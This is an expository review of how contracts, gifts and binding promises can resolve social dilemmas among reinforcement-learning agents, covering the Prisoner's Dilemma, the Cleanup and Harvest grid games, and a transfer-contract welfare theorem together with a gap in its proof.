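# Contracts between agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning

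## Why learning agents fail to cooperate, and what a contract is

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent learns to collect as much reward as it can for itself. In many such environments, the agents end up with less reward than they would by cooperating. One remedy is to let them make contracts, in which they agree before acting to transfer reward among themselves depending on what each agent does.

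### From one learner to several

In the simplest case, a single agent acts in an environment. At each time step the environment is in some state, such as the position of everything on a grid, and the agent takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. The designer defines the reward, and the agent has to learn the policy. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the central idea as specifying the agent's goal and leaving open how it should behave.

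Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.99 a reward of 1 that lies 100 steps ahead counts as about 0.37 now. The value of a policy, from a given starting state, is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The agent tries to find the highest-value policy it can. A common family of algorithms does this using only the agent's own rewards, not those of other agents. The agent acts, and the algorithm compares the rewards that follow with a running prediction, making an action more likely if it turned out better than predicted.

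With several agents, the model becomes a Markov game. There is still one state, but now every agent chooses an action, and the next state depends on all the actions. Agent i receives its own reward, rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ), which may depend on the other agents' actions as well as its own. Its value Vᵢ therefore depends on everyone's policies. Often each agent sees only part of the state. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), for example, each agent sees a 15-by-15 window centred on itself.

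A policy that is excellent against one set of other agents may be poor against another, so there is generally no single best policy. Researchers instead look for sets of policies that are stable against one another.

### Welfare, equilibrium and the Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is small enough to illustrate nearly all the terms. Two agents each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or to defect. In the version that *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) uses, the rewards (agent 1's first) are:

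| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Welfare, the sum of all agents' rewards, is −2 if both cooperate, −3 if one defects, and −4 if both do. Moving from joint defection to joint cooperation is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it leaves at least one agent better off and none worse off. Moving from lone defection to joint cooperation also raises welfare, but it is not a Pareto improvement because the defector drops from 0 to −1. Contracts make use of the fact that the other agent gains 2 from this move, which is more than enough to make up the defector's loss.

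A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. In this game, the only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to defect. An agent that defects gets 0 instead of −1 if the other cooperates, and −2 instead of −3 if the other defects. Either way, the defector gains 1 and the other agent loses 2, so when both defect, each ends up 1 worse off than if both had cooperated.

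In games that unfold over time, a Nash equilibrium can rest on empty threats. Suppose two agents depend on a clean river, and the first can give up 1 unit of reward to fine the second 50. The first agent's policy is to pick apples throughout and, on the last step, to fine the second if it has not cleaned. The second agent cleans, so the first never imposes the fine. If we assume that neither could do better by changing its own policy alone, this is a Nash equilibrium. But the threat is empty, because if the second agent had not cleaned, fining it on the last step would lose the first agent 1 and gain it nothing. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out this threat by requiring that no agent can gain by deviating alone from any point in the game, including points the agents never reach.

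A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) give the example of villagers with free access to a forest. Each profits from every extra tree felled, and together they ruin the forest. Hughes and colleagues use a somewhat looser definition for games with many players and many steps. They sort policies into cooperating and defecting ones and compare the average payoffs of the two as the number of cooperators varies. The game is a dilemma if agents get more from universal cooperation than from either universal defection or being exploited, and if at least one of two temptations, greed and fear, is present. Greed is present when exploiting cooperators yields more than joining them, and fear when defecting among defectors yields more than being the one who cooperates. The Prisoner's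 Dilemma has both. A dilemma with only one of them can be easier to escape. In the Stag Hunt, which has only fear, universal cooperation is an equilibrium, and the agents' difficulty is in reaching it.

### Cleanup and Harvest

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes two grid games as standard benchmarks. Hughes and colleagues explain the rules in detail. In each game, five agents move around a map and earn a reward of 1 for every apple they pick.

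In Cleanup, apples grow in a field fed by a separate body of water. On each step, waste appears in the water with probability 0.5, until it covers 40% of the surface. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and at 40% they stop growing. An episode begins with the water already past that point, so nobody earns anything until somebody cleans. Cleaning earns nothing and takes the agent away from the apples. In the seven-player version in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a widely used collection of multi-agent test games, the cleaning action reaches only a short distance, and the agent has to leave the field to use it.

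In Harvest, whether an apple grows back depends on how many other apples remain within two cells of the spot. The chance per step is 0.05 with three or more neighbours, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none. In a 1,000-step episode, if the neighbours stay in place, a new apple takes about 20 steps on average to grow in a dense patch and about 200 in a patch with one apple left. If the agents strip a patch bare, no apples grow there for the rest of the episode. The sensible policy for the group is to pick from the dense regions and leave the sparse ones alone.

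Cleanup is a public goods problem, in which someone must give up reward to provide what everyone uses, while Harvest is a commons problem, in which everyone must hold back. This matters for contracts because it is easier to count pieces of waste removed than apples left unpicked. Both games also let agents hurt one another. Hughes and colleagues' versions use the fine of 50 described above, while others have a "time-out" beam that temporarily removes its target from play, for 50 steps in the *Melting Pot* version of Cleanup.

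### Why separately trained agents fail

The first cause is that cooperating can lower an agent's own reward. Suppose that cleaning the river yields five extra apples, which five agents share equally, and that the cleaner could have picked two apples in the same time. Cleaning gives the group a net gain of three apples but leaves the cleaner with one fewer. The cleaner's loss would probably be larger in practice, since an agent at the river is likely to get less than an equal share. A learning algorithm that responds to the agent's own reward will, if it works properly, teach that agent to stop cleaning.

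Even an agent that would gain in the long run from restraint may never learn this. It gets the apple at once, while the damage appears perhaps hundreds of steps later, mixed with the effects of four other agents' actions. Working out which past actions raised or lowered a later reward is called temporal credit assignment, and Hughes and colleagues name it as one of two obstacles in these games. The other is collective action. Agents have to arrive at suitable policies together, while each agent's learning changes the conditions under which the others learn.

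Their experiments support this. Agents trained with a standard algorithm on their own rewards failed to reach socially beneficial outcomes in either game. The researchers then reduced an agent's reward whenever it was earning more than the others. In Cleanup, two agents in each group of five came to clean steadily under this change. The benefit disappeared when the reduction was delayed, which is good evidence that the timing of the incentive, and not only its size, had been part of the problem. Paying an agent as it removes the waste ought to help with both.

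Hughes and colleagues object to encouraging cooperation by giving every agent the group's total reward, because an agent then collects reward for apples it did nothing to produce and its idleness goes unnoticed. They say this problem gets worse as the group grows, and that the total may not be available in realistic settings, for example because of privacy. If the agents work for different owners, there may also be nobody with the authority to impose such a scheme.

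Left to themselves, agents in Harvest sometimes reach a sustainable state without really cooperating, so reaching one is weak evidence that they have learned restraint. *Gossip Agents* (2026) summarises earlier work in which learners first explored, then overharvested until returns collapsed, and finally learned to remove rivals with the time-out beam, which left fewer agents picking and let the apples recover.

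Agents that don't learn from scratch also struggle to cooperate. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested agents built on language models in open-ended versions of both games. Current frontier models showed some promise, but none fully resolved either dilemma. In the cleaning game, the agents contributed actively at first but drifted into free-riding over successive trials, leaving fewer and fewer to do the work. One agent wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." This describes the incentive accurately, but an agent can no longer rely on the others once enough of them reason the same way.

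### Three things that go by the name of contract

Researchers use the word "contract" for at least three different arrangements, and a result about one of them does not automatically hold for another.

- **A transfer of reward.** The agents agree on a rule that moves reward between them depending on states and actions, with payments summing to zero: for each piece of waste that one agent removes from the river, the other four pay it 0.1 each.
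- **A binding limit on actions.** The agreement itself restricts what an agent can do: two agents sign up to clean for the first 200 steps, and until those steps are over they cannot go and pick apples.
- **A rule that an agent may follow or break.** The agents settle on what each ought to do, but every action stays open to them: they agree to take turns at the river, and one whose turn has come can still stay in the orchard.

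Only the last of these, the breakable rule, allows breach, which means failing to do what an agreement in force requires. An agent with a transfer contract can leave the river dirty and forgo the payment without breaking the contract. It cannot withhold a payment it owes, because the payment is part of how the game computes rewards. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* states explicitly that its framework has no concept of "breaking" a contract. An agent under a binding limit cannot take the forbidden action at all. A breakable rule needs something further to make the agent comply, such as the prospect of a fine or the loss of future partners.

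Willis and colleagues make similar distinctions. They treat norms as soft constraints, which agents usually follow because doing so is usually in their interest. They prefer transfers of reward to contracts that specify actions, partly because a full contract of that kind would have to cover every combination of actions in every state. In their proposal, agents commit once, before play, to hand over fixed proportions of their future rewards. They leave open how to make agents keep that commitment, but mention reputation as one possibility.

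The idea that a payment can resolve a conflict of interest is much older than these games. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, imagined a farmer whose crops are trampled by a neighbour's cattle. If the third steer destroys $3 worth of crops, the farmer will pay up to $3 to have it removed. Provided that bargaining costs nothing, the herd ends up the same size whether or not the law makes the neighbour pay for damage. In computing, the word "contract" goes back at least to Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, where a processor announces a task, others bid for it, and the announcer awards a contract to the most suitable bidder. Smith's processors were all working on the same problem, so the contract only had to assign the task and didn't need to give any processor an incentive to do it.

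## A contract as an agreed transfer of reward

Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed a general model of transfer contracts in which agents negotiate briefly before the game. One agent proposes a contract, and any agent can veto it. If none does, the contract changes the agents' rewards until the game ends. The model first appeared in a 2022 preprint, *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell presented it at a conference in *Get It in Writing* (2023), and Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues extended it in a journal article, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024).

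### What a contract consists of

The model starts from a Markov game in which every agent sees the whole state. In state s the agents choose a joint action a, one action each, and agent i receives the reward Rᵢ(s, a). A contract is a function θ that gives a list of payments for every combination of state and joint action:

θ(s, a) = (θ₁, θ₂, …, θₙ), where θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ = 0

A positive entry is reward that the agent receives, and a negative entry is reward that it gives up. The function has one more value, θ(acc), which lists the transfers that agents make once, when they sign. These transfers also sum to zero.

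Because the payments cancel out, they do not change the total reward by themselves. A contract raises welfare only by giving agents a reason to act differently.

In Cleanup, one agent might offer to pay another an amount r for each polluted square that it clears. If agent 1 makes this offer to agent 2, the payments are (−r, +r) whenever agent 2 clears a square, and (0, 0) otherwise. With more agents, a single payer may not be enough. In the earlier illustration with five agents, cleaning left the cleaner one apple worse off, so it needs a payment of more than 1. Each of the others gains only one apple from the cleaning, so none of them would pay that much alone. Together they gain four apples, so if they split the payment equally, any total between 1 and 4 leaves all five agents better off. With payments of (+2, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5), the cleaner has a net gain of 1 and each of the others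 has a net gain of 0.5.

### The augmented game

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell build the negotiation into the game itself, which gives what they call the augmented game. It runs as follows:

1. One agent, whom the rules name in advance as the proposer, picks a contract θ from the contract space Θ.
2. All agents, including the proposer, accept or reject it at the same time.
3. If all accept, they make the signing payments and the original game begins with θ in force. In state s, agent i now receives Rᵢ(s, a) + θᵢ(s, a).
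4. If even one agent rejects, the original game begins with its original rewards.

A contract in force changes only the agents' rewards. The available actions and the transitions between states stay the same, so agents cannot breach the contract.

The contract becomes part of the state. The state is (s, θ) if the agents have signed θ and (s, 0) if they have signed nothing, and their policies can differ between the two. But (s, 0) does not record which offer failed or who turned it down. Since policies in this model depend only on the current state, the agents play the same way after every rejection and cannot later punish an agent for making a stingy offer or vetoing a good one.

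Agent j's outside option is therefore a fixed number, Vⱼ(s₀, 0), the value it expects from the original game starting in the first state, s₀. An agent can veto any contract under which it expects less than this, so in equilibrium no agent ends up worse off than if the negotiation had failed.

Agents could also make empty threats about contracts. In an example from Christoffersen and colleagues, one agent in Cleanup has a policy of never cleaning, even under a contract that would make cleaning worthwhile for it, so another agent never proposes one. This can be a Nash equilibrium, but it is not subgame-perfect, because subgame perfection requires sensible behaviour under every contract in the space, including those that nobody proposes.

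### A fine in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma needs only a very simple contract, in which an agent that defects pays a fine f to the other. If both defect, both pay and the payments cancel. The rewards become:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3 + f, −f |
| **Agent 1 defects** | −f, −3 + f | −2, −2 |

If the other agent cooperates, cooperating yields −1 and defecting yields −f. If the other agent defects, cooperating yields −3 + f and defecting yields −2. Any fine f above 1 therefore makes cooperation dominant, meaning that it is the better choice in both cases. The threshold is the same in both because defecting in the original game gains an agent exactly 1, whatever the other agent does.

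Christoffersen and colleagues use a fine of 1.5:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

The only Nash equilibrium is now for both to cooperate. With a fine of 0.5, the agents would still defect. Against a cooperator, an agent would get −0.5 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Against a defector, it would get −2 by defecting and −2.5 by cooperating. With a fine of exactly 1, each agent gets −1 if the other cooperates and −2 if the other defects, regardless of what it does itself. Every combination of actions is then an equilibrium, including mutual cooperation, but neither agent gains anything by choosing to cooperate.

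Above the threshold, the size of the fine doesn't affect what the agents earn in equilibrium, because nobody ever pays it. Each agent gets −1 whether the fine is 1.5 or 50. The size does matter if agents make mistakes, as they often do while still learning, because a single accidental defection under a fine of 50 would move 50 units of reward from the defector to the other agent.

Would the agents sign? If they do not, they play the original game, both defect, and each gets −2. If they sign the contract with the fine of 1.5, both cooperate and each gets −1. Putting in these later results, the choice between accepting and rejecting becomes a small game of its own:

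| | Agent 2 accepts | Agent 2 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 accepts** | −1, −1 | −2, −2 |
| **Agent 1 rejects** | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

An agent that expects the other to accept the contract does better by accepting too, so there is an equilibrium in which both accept and then cooperate. Unlike in the original dilemma, neither agent can gain by defecting.

### The welfare theorem

The main theorem extends the example to every fully observed Markov game. If the contract space is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the augmented game maximises welfare. In equilibrium, the agents sign a contract and follow policies that give the highest total reward possible in the original game.

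This combines the claim that the best outcome is an equilibrium with the much stronger claim that there are no worse equilibria. The Stag Hunt, for instance, satisfies the first without any contract, but not the second.

"Rich enough" is a demanding condition. If rewards in the original game lie between −Rmax and Rmax, the contract space has to include every contract whose payments lie between −Rmax/(1 − γ) and Rmax/(1 − γ). The upper limit is the largest discounted total reward an agent could collect in the original game. With rewards of at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, it is 100. The payments can also differ for every state and every joint action. A transfer contract this general is as long as the contracts over joint actions that *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* criticises as burdensome to specify.

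Rich contract spaces are sufficient for the theorem, but some games need far less. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a space containing only the fine of 1.5 permits full cooperation.

### How the proof works

The proof follows the proposer's interests. Write W* for the highest welfare that the agents could reach in the original game. Payments sum to zero, so under any contract the agents together receive at most W*. Every agent other than the proposer must expect at least its outside option, or it will reject. The proposer can therefore get no more than what is left:

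Vᵢ ≤ W* − Σⱼ≠ᵢ Vⱼ(s₀, 0)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, W* and the other agent's outside option are both −2, so the proposer can get at most −2 − (−2) = 0. The contract with only a fine gives it less, −1.

A contract that reaches the limit has to make the agents act optimally and then divide the resulting reward among them. To make them act optimally, the contract specifies a plan that maximises welfare. Choosing everyone's actions together is an ordinary one-agent problem, which has an optimal policy that never randomises when there are finitely many states and actions. The plan can therefore name one action for each agent in each state. An agent that takes any other action gives up some of its reward, which is split equally among the other agents. If this penalty is large enough, following the plan is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium once the contract is in force. The Prisoner's Dilemma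 contract is the two-agent case, with "cooperate" as the plan.

An agent that would earn more under the plan than from its outside option pays the proposer the difference when it signs. If it would earn less, the proposer pays it the difference. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other agent earns −1 under the plan and −2 outside it, so it pays 1 at signing. It ends up with −2 and the proposer with 0, the most the proposer can get. (These figures ignore the one step of discounting between signing and play.) The proposer takes the entire gain from cooperation. This is unfair to the other agent, but the proof depends on it, because a proposer that keeps everything above a fixed amount earns most by maximizing the total reward.

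The other agent is now indifferent between accepting and rejecting, so it might still reject. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* deals with this in its appendix by adding a small bonus ε. Suppose the other agent rejects any offer worth exactly −2 to it but accepts anything better. The proposer could offer −1.9 and keep −0.1, or offer −1.99 and keep −0.01. Whatever bonus it offers, it would do better by halving it, so it has no best offer. Every agent in an equilibrium must play a best response, so the other agent cannot follow this rule in equilibrium and must accept an offer that leaves it indifferent.

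In equilibrium the proposer gets the full W* − Σⱼ≠ᵢ Vⱼ(s₀, 0). The others get at least their outside options, so the agents together must receive W*, which is possible only if their actions maximise welfare.

### When everyone rejects

The bonus argument relies on an agent being able to bring a contract into force by accepting it, but under the rules of the augmented game this works only if all the other agents accept too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma table for accepting and rejecting, if agent 2 rejects, agent 1 gets −2 whether it accepts or not, and the same is true for agent 2 if agent 1 rejects. Both rejecting is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the accept-or-reject game.

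Mutual defection also survives the stricter test of subgame perfection. Suppose that both agents reject every contract and then defect. Under the contract with the fine of 1.5, they would cooperate, and under any other contract they would play some equilibrium of the game that it creates. Neither agent can gain by deviating alone at any point. One acceptance does not bring a contract into force, and the other agent would reject any better offer from the proposer. The theorem as stated rules out this equilibrium, which has a welfare of −4, the lowest in the game.

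The appendix does not close this gap. Its bonus step removes equilibria in which an indifferent agent rejects an offer that it could have brought into force. Here no agent can bring an offer into force, so a bonus of any size has no effect. In the journal version, Haupt and colleagues state the result in the same strong form, for all subgame-perfect equilibria of all fully observable games. Under the model's definition of acceptance, only the weaker claim holds, that there is always an equilibrium in which agents sign and maximise welfare.

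Joint rejection is strange behavior, since each agent votes against a contract that would benefit it. Rejecting such a contract is weakly dominated, meaning that it is never better for the agent than accepting and is worse if everyone else accepts. The bad equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma disappears if we assume that agents never cast weakly dominated votes, but subgame perfection does not include that assumption.

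Changing the voting procedure also works. With two agents, it is enough to count a proposal as the proposer's own acceptance, because the other agent then decides alone. With three or more, the agents can answer one after another. If all the earlier agents have accepted, the last agent's answer decides the outcome, so it accepts any proposal that makes it better off. The agent before it can foresee this and accepts too, and so on back to the first. Proposals with a small bonus are then certain to be accepted, and the original proof works again.

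Economists have found that the signing procedure matters in a related problem. Watson's *Contractual Chains* studies parties that can contract only with their neighbours in a network but are affected by the actions of parties further away. Watson constructs a procedure that has nearly efficient equilibria for any underlying game and any connected network. A critical property of this procedure is that parties can form or cancel contracts in sequence.

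For learning agents, the problem is more about how often they get useful feedback than about logic. An agent can learn that accepting increases its reward only from the times when all the others happen to accept. With eight agents, if each of the others accepts at random half the time, this happens once in 128 proposals. If each accepts one time in ten, it happens once in ten million. Two agents that start with random behaviour would probably learn to accept good contracts, but a large group that has drifted into rejecting them could keep doing so for a very long time.

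### Detecting who deviated

In the general proof, the payments have to depend on every agent's actions, because the fine depends on what each agent did. Often these actions can be inferred from the resulting state, without a separate record of them. For example, if agent 3 was supposed to clear a square of the river, and on the next step the square is still dirty and agent 3 is standing in the orchard, the state is enough to show that agent 3 didn't follow the plan.

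Christoffersen and colleagues turn this into a formal condition. For a given state and plan, one list contains every state that could come next if all agents follow the plan. Each agent also has a list of the states that could come next if that agent alone deviates, so n agents give n + 1 lists. Deviations are detectable if, in every state, no next state appears on more than one list. Anyone comparing the states before and after can then tell whether an agent deviated, and which one.

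If some welfare-maximising plan meets this condition, then by the second part of the theorem the same conclusion holds with a smaller contract space, whose dimension is at most |S|², where |S| is the number of states. The payments need to depend only on the states before and after a transition, and there are |S|² such pairs.

Suppose ten agents each have two actions, which gives 1,024 joint actions. The state has 11 possible values, showing either that nobody deviated on the last step or which agent did. A general contract has to cover 11 × 1,024 = 11,264 combinations of state and joint action, while a contract over pairs of states has to cover only 121. *Get It in Writing* describes the saving as a factor equal to the number of joint actions. But because contracts are defined over states and joint actions, the comparison is between |S|² and |S| times the number of joint actions, so the bound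 is lower only if there are fewer states than joint actions. Grid games usually have more states than joint actions. Five agents with eight actions each have 32,768 joint actions, while a river of only 20 squares, each either clean or dirty, already has over a million states. In such a game, detectability means the contract can do without any record of actions, but it does not make the contract short.

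Detectability is also a strict condition. It fails if new waste can appear, however rarely, on a square in the same step in which an agent clears it, because cleaning and idling can then lead to the same next state. It also fails if an agent that should have waited takes another action that has no effect on the state, even though nobody would want to fine it for that. When detectability fails, the general theorem still applies, but the contract has to depend on actions.

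It matters that the payments can depend on who deviated, and not only on whether somebody did. Imagine a Prisoner's Dilemma contract that depends only on the number of defectors. Let agent 2 pay agent 1 an amount t₀ if nobody defects and t₁ if exactly one agent does (a negative amount is a payment in the other direction). Agent 1 prefers joint cooperation to defecting alone if

−1 + t₀ ≥ 0 + t₁, so t₀ − t₁ ≥ 1

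and agent 2 prefers it if

−1 − t₀ ≥ 0 − t₁, so t₁ − t₀ ≥ 1

Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2, which is impossible, so no contract of this kind can make joint cooperation an equilibrium, however large the payments. Any transfer that discourages one agent from defecting alone encourages the other to do so, because the reward one agent loses goes to the other.

### Partial observability and richer contracts

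When agents see only part of the state, the information a contract can use may be just as limited. In the journal version, Haupt and colleagues also show that, for general contract spaces, richer spaces lead to higher welfare even under partial observability. This result is weaker than the main theorem because it does not guarantee that the agents reach the highest possible welfare. But a designer can still improve the outcome by allowing richer contracts, without first solving the problem of partial observability.

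The contract that depends only on the number of defectors shows what a partial improvement looks like. Let agent 2 pay agent 1 an amount of 1.5 if both defect, and nothing otherwise. Agent 1 now defects whatever happens, and agent 2, facing −3 if it cooperates and −3.5 if it defects, cooperates. If agent 1 also pays agent 2 an amount of 1.5 at signing, each ends up with −1.5, so both prefer this odd arrangement to the −2 that they would get without a contract. Welfare is −4 with no contract, −3 with this one, and −2 with a fine that depends on who defected. (As long as the agents don't randomise, −3 is the best that counting defectors can achieve. If they do, a contract with very large payments can bring welfare closer to −2, though never all the way.)

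Signing payments are one reason to expect that allowing more contracts will help rather than harm. If the agents have the same information when they sign and can make signing payments of any size, the proposer can keep all the reward above the others' outside options. It therefore picks the contract with the highest total reward, and adding more contracts cannot lower that maximum.

Without signing payments, a larger space of possible contracts can lower welfare. Suppose that two agents get 0 each if they sign nothing, and that the only available contract gives them 3 each. The proposer offers it, the other agent accepts, and welfare is 6. Now add a second contract that gives the proposer 4 and the other agent 1. The proposer offers that instead, the other agent accepts because 1 is better than 0, and welfare falls to 5. With signing payments, the proposer would offer the first contract,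 because it could extract 6 from that contract and only 5 from the second.

Richer contract spaces also make learning harder for agents that must find good contracts by trial and error. Haupt and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between exploration and exploitation, because a larger space contains better contracts but agents have to search through more bad ones to find them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the proposer can choose only a fine, and picks one at random between 0 and 2, it has an even chance of making cooperation dominant. If it instead picks a separate payment at random, between −2 and 2, for each of the four combinations of actions, the chance that joint cooperation is even an equilibrium is 1 in 48.

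## Gifts, one-sided promises and binding commitments to act

The fine of 1.5 makes two agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it depends on what each agent does. It takes effect only if both accept it, and neither can withdraw it afterwards. Researchers have proposed several other ways for agents to pay or bind one another, but most lack at least one of these properties.

### Gifts during play

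The simplest way to let agents reward one another is to give them an extra action for doing so. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) introduced this method and called it gifting. A gift has no terms, so the recipient keeps the reward whatever it does, and the giver can stop giving at any time.

In a game that agents play only once, gifts leave the equilibria as they were. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, prove this for n agents that each choose an action and a gift at the same moment, with every gift split equally among the others. If agent i gives gᵢ, it receives

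rᵢ(a) − gᵢ + (sum of the other agents' gifts)/(n − 1)

The first and last terms do not depend on gᵢ, so the agent always does better by giving nothing. In equilibrium nobody gives, and the agents play the original game. For example, suppose that agent 1 cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma and gives agent 2 a gift of 1.5. Agent 2 now gets 0.5 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting, instead of −1 and 0, so it still gains 1 by defecting.

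Christoffersen and colleagues cite this proof for the general claim that gifting cannot change a game's Nash equilibria. Wang and colleagues themselves point out that this is too broad for games with many steps, because an agent can make its later behaviour depend on whether it has received a gift. For example, one equilibrium of a Prisoner's Dilemma that repeats forever with γ = 0.99 has both agents cooperate and agent 1 give agent 2 a gift of 0.5 each round. If either departs from this, both defect without gifts from then on. Agent 1 gets −1.5 per round. It could gain 1.5 once by defecting and keeping the gift, but it would then lose 0.5 in every later round, a discounted total of 49.5. Agent 2 has even less reason to depart. Cooperation can also be an equilibrium without gifts, but gifts add new ways of dividing the benefit.

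Even in one-shot games, gifts can affect which equilibrium learning agents reach. Wang and colleagues trained agents on the Stag Hunt, where two agents get 2 each if they hunt together, and an agent that forages gets 1 whatever the other does. An agent that hunts alone takes a loss. The researchers ran 1,024 training runs for each setting, with gifts of 10, and counted how many ended with both agents hunting:

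| Loss from hunting alone | Without gifting | With gifting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| 6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |

With four agents and a loss of 6, the improvement was only from 5.1% to 7.4%.

They argue that gifts make hunting less risky. But in a one-shot game, a gift adds the same amount to the recipient's reward whether it hunts or forages, so it doesn't change how much worse hunting alone is than foraging. The effect more likely comes from the way agents learn. Giving away 10 reduces an agent's reward so much that agents soon stop doing it. Under the gradient updates that Wang and colleagues analyse, this shift most increases the probability of whichever gift-free action an agent already uses most, which is sometimes hunting.

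Lupu and Precup tested gifting with ten agents in Harvest. An agent could fire a beam that split a gift of 1 among the agents within range. Under one rule, the giver lost what it gave. Under two others, it gave from a budget that it could not use for itself, set at either 40 per episode or 1 for every two apples it picked. Agents with budgets went through the same collapse in returns as agents that could not give, from about episode 1,500 to episode 3,500. Agents that lost what they gave avoided the collapse and reached their best performance nearly 2,000 episodes earlier than the rest. They did so because they started removing one another with the time-out beam sooner, not because they had learned restraint. Every group ended up with the same average number of agents in play.

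### Promises that one agent makes alone

Unlike a gift, a promise can depend on what the recipient does. Suppose each agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, without consulting the other, binds itself to pay 1.5 if the other cooperates. The payments cancel if both cooperate, and if only one does, it receives 1.5 from the defector. The resulting rewards are the same as under the agreed fine of 1.5, so both agents cooperate.

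The difficulty is in getting agents to make these promises. If agent 2 has promised 1.5, agent 1 can promise only 1.01. Both still cooperate, and agent 1 now gets −0.51 instead of −1. Promises of exactly 1 are stable, because neither agent can then do better with any other promise, but this depends on the particular rewards. Let a lone defector get 0.5 instead of 0:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
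|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0.5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0.5, −3 | −2, −2 |

Now no pair of promises makes full cooperation an equilibrium. Whatever agent 2 has promised, agent 1 can guarantee that it will defect by promising to pay agent 2 a large enough amount, such as 10, if agent 1 cooperates. Agent 1 also promises to pay 1.1 if it defects and agent 2 cooperates. Agent 2 then gets −1.9 by cooperating and −2 by defecting, so it cooperates, and agent 1 gets 0.5 − 1.1 = −0.6. (If agent 2 has promised payments in these outcomes too, agent 1 adjusts the 1.1.) Full cooperation yields −2 in total, so at least one agent gets −1 or less from it, and that agent would do better by making promises like these. This strategy is profitable whenever an agent gains more by defecting against a cooperator (here 1.5) than against a defector (here 1).

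Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, showed that when players make binding promises of this kind before a game, the outcome is not always efficient, even if everyone has complete information and contracts cost nothing to write. Coase's argument about bargaining therefore depends on what kind of agreement the parties can make.

One-sided promises can also lower welfare in a game whose best outcome is already an equilibrium. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, give the example of two drivers heading towards each other. If the first swerves and the second goes straight, they get 1 and 2. If the first goes straight and the second swerves, they get 2 and 0. The first driver promises to pay the second 20 if the first swerves while the second goes straight. This promise makes the first driver certain to go straight,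 so the second swerves. The first driver gains 1, but total welfare falls from 3 to 2.

### Letting the other side refuse

Requiring acceptance can prevent these tricks, but only if an agent can base its answer on what the other has offered. *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments* (Yamada, 2003) first considers players that simultaneously announce their promises and the outcomes in which they will accept payment. This does not prevent the tricks in a Prisoner's Dilemma like the altered one above. To stop agent 1 from defecting alone, agent 2 must accept the large payment that agent 1 would then owe. But the same acceptance also covers a smaller payment, so agent 1 can promise 1.1 instead and profit by defecting.

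Yamada then lets each player's acceptance depend on the promises others have made. Agent 2 can now accept the expected promise and reject any other. If agent 1 tries the trick, agent 2 rejects the promise, both defect, and agent 1 gets −2 instead of the −1 it would get by making the expected promise. With two players, this is enough to make full cooperation an equilibrium. In the proof for larger groups, Yamada also cancels every payment unless everyone accepts. The veto in the augmented game of Christoffersen and colleagues protects agents in much the same way.

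Geffner and colleagues reach a similar result by holding a vote once all the promises are public, in which any player can cancel all of them. But they consider this power unrealistic, since it lets players void contracts that are binding on others. They instead have players build up promises slowly. In each round, a player can add at most a small amount to what it promises to give up in any outcome, either by paying another player or by destroying the reward. Promises already made stay in force, and another round follows only if everyone agrees.

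In the altered dilemma, each agent could promise to destroy some of its own reward if it defects alone, raising the amount by 0.25 per round. After seven rounds, a lone defector would lose 1.75 and end up with −1.25, so it would prefer to cooperate with a cooperator and get −1. Joint defection also remains an equilibrium, because an agent that cooperates with a defector still gets −3, so the agents can use joint defection to punish tricks. An agent would have to offer more than 1 to make the other cooperate with a defector, but it can add only 0.25 before the other stops the process, and both then defect and get −2.

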